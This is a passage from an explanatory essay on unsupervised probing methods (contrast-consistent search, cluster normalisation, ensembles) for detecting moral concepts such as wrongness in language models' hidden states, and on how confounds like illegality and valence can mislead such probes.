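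The last row of the table is the hardest to deal with. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, because this helps them predict what such people write. If one of these sets of beliefs is coherent, it will pass any test of coherence. This is the human simulator problem again, and only acts that the model and most people judge differently can expose it.

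Illegality is easier to separate from wrongness because an invented law can apply to any act. The following set varies the law and the act independently.

| Law in Mira's town | What Mira did at dinner | Wrong? | Illegal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids reading aloud at the table | Read out her sister's diary to amuse the guests | Yes | Yes |
| Permits reading aloud at the table | Read out her sister's diary to amuse the guests | Yes | No |
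| Forbids reading aloud at the table | Read out a birthday poem to amuse the guests | No | Yes |
| Permits reading aloud at the table | Read out a birthday poem to amuse the guests | No | No |

A researcher would write perhaps 200 such sets of four, each with its own act and law, and turn every scenario into a contrast pair by adding "Was this wrong? Yes" to one copy and "Was this wrong? No" to the other.

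Suppose the researcher first trains a probe without labels on ordinary scenarios about thefts, assaults and favours, where wrongness and illegality coincide 90% of the time. A probe that detects only illegality would match 90% of the moral labels and seem to succeed. On the 800 crossed scenarios, it would match 50% of the moral labels and 100% of the legal ones. A probe that detects wrongness would match 100% of the moral labels and 50% of the legal ones.

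Training a new probe on the crossed scenarios themselves instead shows which of the two properties is more salient when neither predicts the other. A result near 50% on both would suggest that the probe found a third property, such as the topic.

The set doesn't separate wrongness from valence, because reading out a diary is more unpleasant than reading out a poem. The laws should be silly ones, because some people think that breaking any law is a little wrong.

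*Disambiguating Moral Circuits* uses twin pairs in a similar way to separate morality from prudence. One pair contrasts "Driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt" with "Driving off without fastening your own seatbelt". A classifier trained on Liga and colleagues' main pairs picked out the moral member of 90% of the 23 twin pairs. So the models represent the distinction, but a method that follows variance might not find it.

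### Removing the distracting feature

Laurito and colleagues proposed cluster normalisation as a remedy. It changes the step that subtracts averages before training.

1. Average the hidden states of the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question. This largely cancels whatever differs between them, including which one is true, and leaves what they share.
2. Group the questions by these averages with a clustering algorithm. Reviews ending in "Banana" should fall into one group and reviews ending in "Shed" into another.
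3. Within each group, subtract the average of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, do the same for the "No" versions, and rescale both.
4. Train the probe on the result.

In the table of invented numbers for "Banana" and "Shed", every "positive" version in the Banana group has the value +1, so subtracting the group's average leaves zero, and the probe can no longer rely on that number by mistake.

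| Mistral-7B, accuracy on review sentiment | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, contrast-consistent search | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words, principal components | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion, contrast-consistent search | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion, principal components | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The method did not reduce sensitivity to prompts. Canavan and colleagues also found no appreciable improvement with a less artificial distraction, in which a professor endorsed one of the maths solutions. This may be because the professor named a different number in each problem, so the prompts shared no fixed phrase that would sort them into clear groups.

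Moral data would present two further difficulties. Unpleasantness comes in degrees, so the scenarios may not form clusters at all. And unlike "Banana", it is correlated with wrongness. Suppose the algorithm does produce an unpleasant group in which 90% of the acts are wrong and a pleasant group in which 10% are. If a number in the hidden state is +1 for true "Yes" versions and −1 for false ones, its variance over a balanced dataset is 1. Subtracting each group's average lowers the variance to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The method would remove valence, but also most of the variance due to wrongness, and some unrelated feature might then have more. (The rescaling could restore part of it.)

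Canavan and colleagues tried ensembles, reasoning that a less salient feature may be right when the most salient one is wrong. They combined up to 256 random probes or principal components, either by majority agreement or by how well each did on an easy labelled task, judging which of two numbers is larger. They also trained single probes on the consistency loss and the easy labels together. These methods sometimes helped, and ensembles of principal components were the exception on LIAR, but none was reliable across the tests.

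For a moral probe, the easy labelled data might be acts that everybody judges alike. These would supply human labels without teaching the probe how annotators treat borderline cases. But murder is wrong, illegal, unpleasant and widely condemned, so a label on it doesn't help to choose among those properties. The easy cases would need to separate these properties while still being clear, such as charming a widow out of her savings, which is pleasant to read about but wrong, and amputating a gangrenous leg, which is unpleasant to read about but not wrong.

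### When salience is what one wants

Alizadeh and colleagues accept that internal coherence maximisation works only when the target concept is salient to the model. They also think it avoids the problem that Farquhar and colleagues identified, because it requires each label to be predictable from the others. That requirement rules out arbitrary labellings but not other coherent ones. The relabelling method that Canavan and colleagues tested produces labels about as accurate as those from coherence maximisation, and its labels also followed political leaning when the question was about facts.

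A bolder reply is that researchers should be looking for a salient moral feature. If they want to know how a model classifies human conduct, rather than whether its classifications match annotators' labels, then the distinction that most shapes its hidden states is arguably the answer.

Salience depends on both the model and the dataset. Suppose a property puts true versions at +a and false ones at −a. If a share r of the "Yes" versions are true, the property's variance is 4r(1 − r)a². Let a be 2 for wrongness and 1 for whether the scenario mentions an animal. When half the acts are wrong and half the scenarios mention animals, the variances are 4 and 1, so wrongness is more salient. If only 5% of the acts are wrong, the variance for wrongness falls to 0.76, and mentioning an animal becomes the more salient property even though the model is the same.

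A salient feature may also have little effect on the model's verdicts, since activations can vary a great deal along a direction that no later layer uses. The bolder reply therefore works best for a modest purpose, such as a quick first sorting of ten thousand scenarios, where it may not matter whether the feature is wrongness or something that usually accompanies it.

### Choosing by salience or by labels

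Supervised probes fail differently. Suppose valence matches the annotators' verdicts on 85% of a set of acts. The training loss penalizes a supervised probe that uses only valence for its errors on the other 15%, so training adds other features until the probe fits the annotators better, whether or not the model combines those features itself. An unsupervised probe isn't penalized for those errors, so if it has converged on valence, it stays at 85% however many scenarios the researcher adds.

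In the experiments with distractions, adding random words to the reviews lowered the accuracy of the unsupervised methods on Mistral-7B to about 50%, while the supervised probe still scored 94%. The probe's labels recorded the reviews' sentiment, which the added words did not help predict. Training on those labels would have produced a sentiment probe regardless of the model's own judgment of the film.

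A different panel of annotators would therefore change a supervised moral probe but not an unsupervised one. The unsupervised probe could still change with the prompt or the mix of scenarios, even if every verdict stayed the same. The researcher's choices still matter without labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that even contrast-consistent search needs a dataset with clear positive and negative cases, and someone has to decide which cases are clear.

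Supervised methods need correct labels for what the model knows, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that no well-defined procedure produces them. They leave open whether supervised or unsupervised methods have the harder problem. Valence is both salient and a good predictor of human labels, so if a supervised and an unsupervised moral probe agree on ordinary scenarios, both may be detecting valence.
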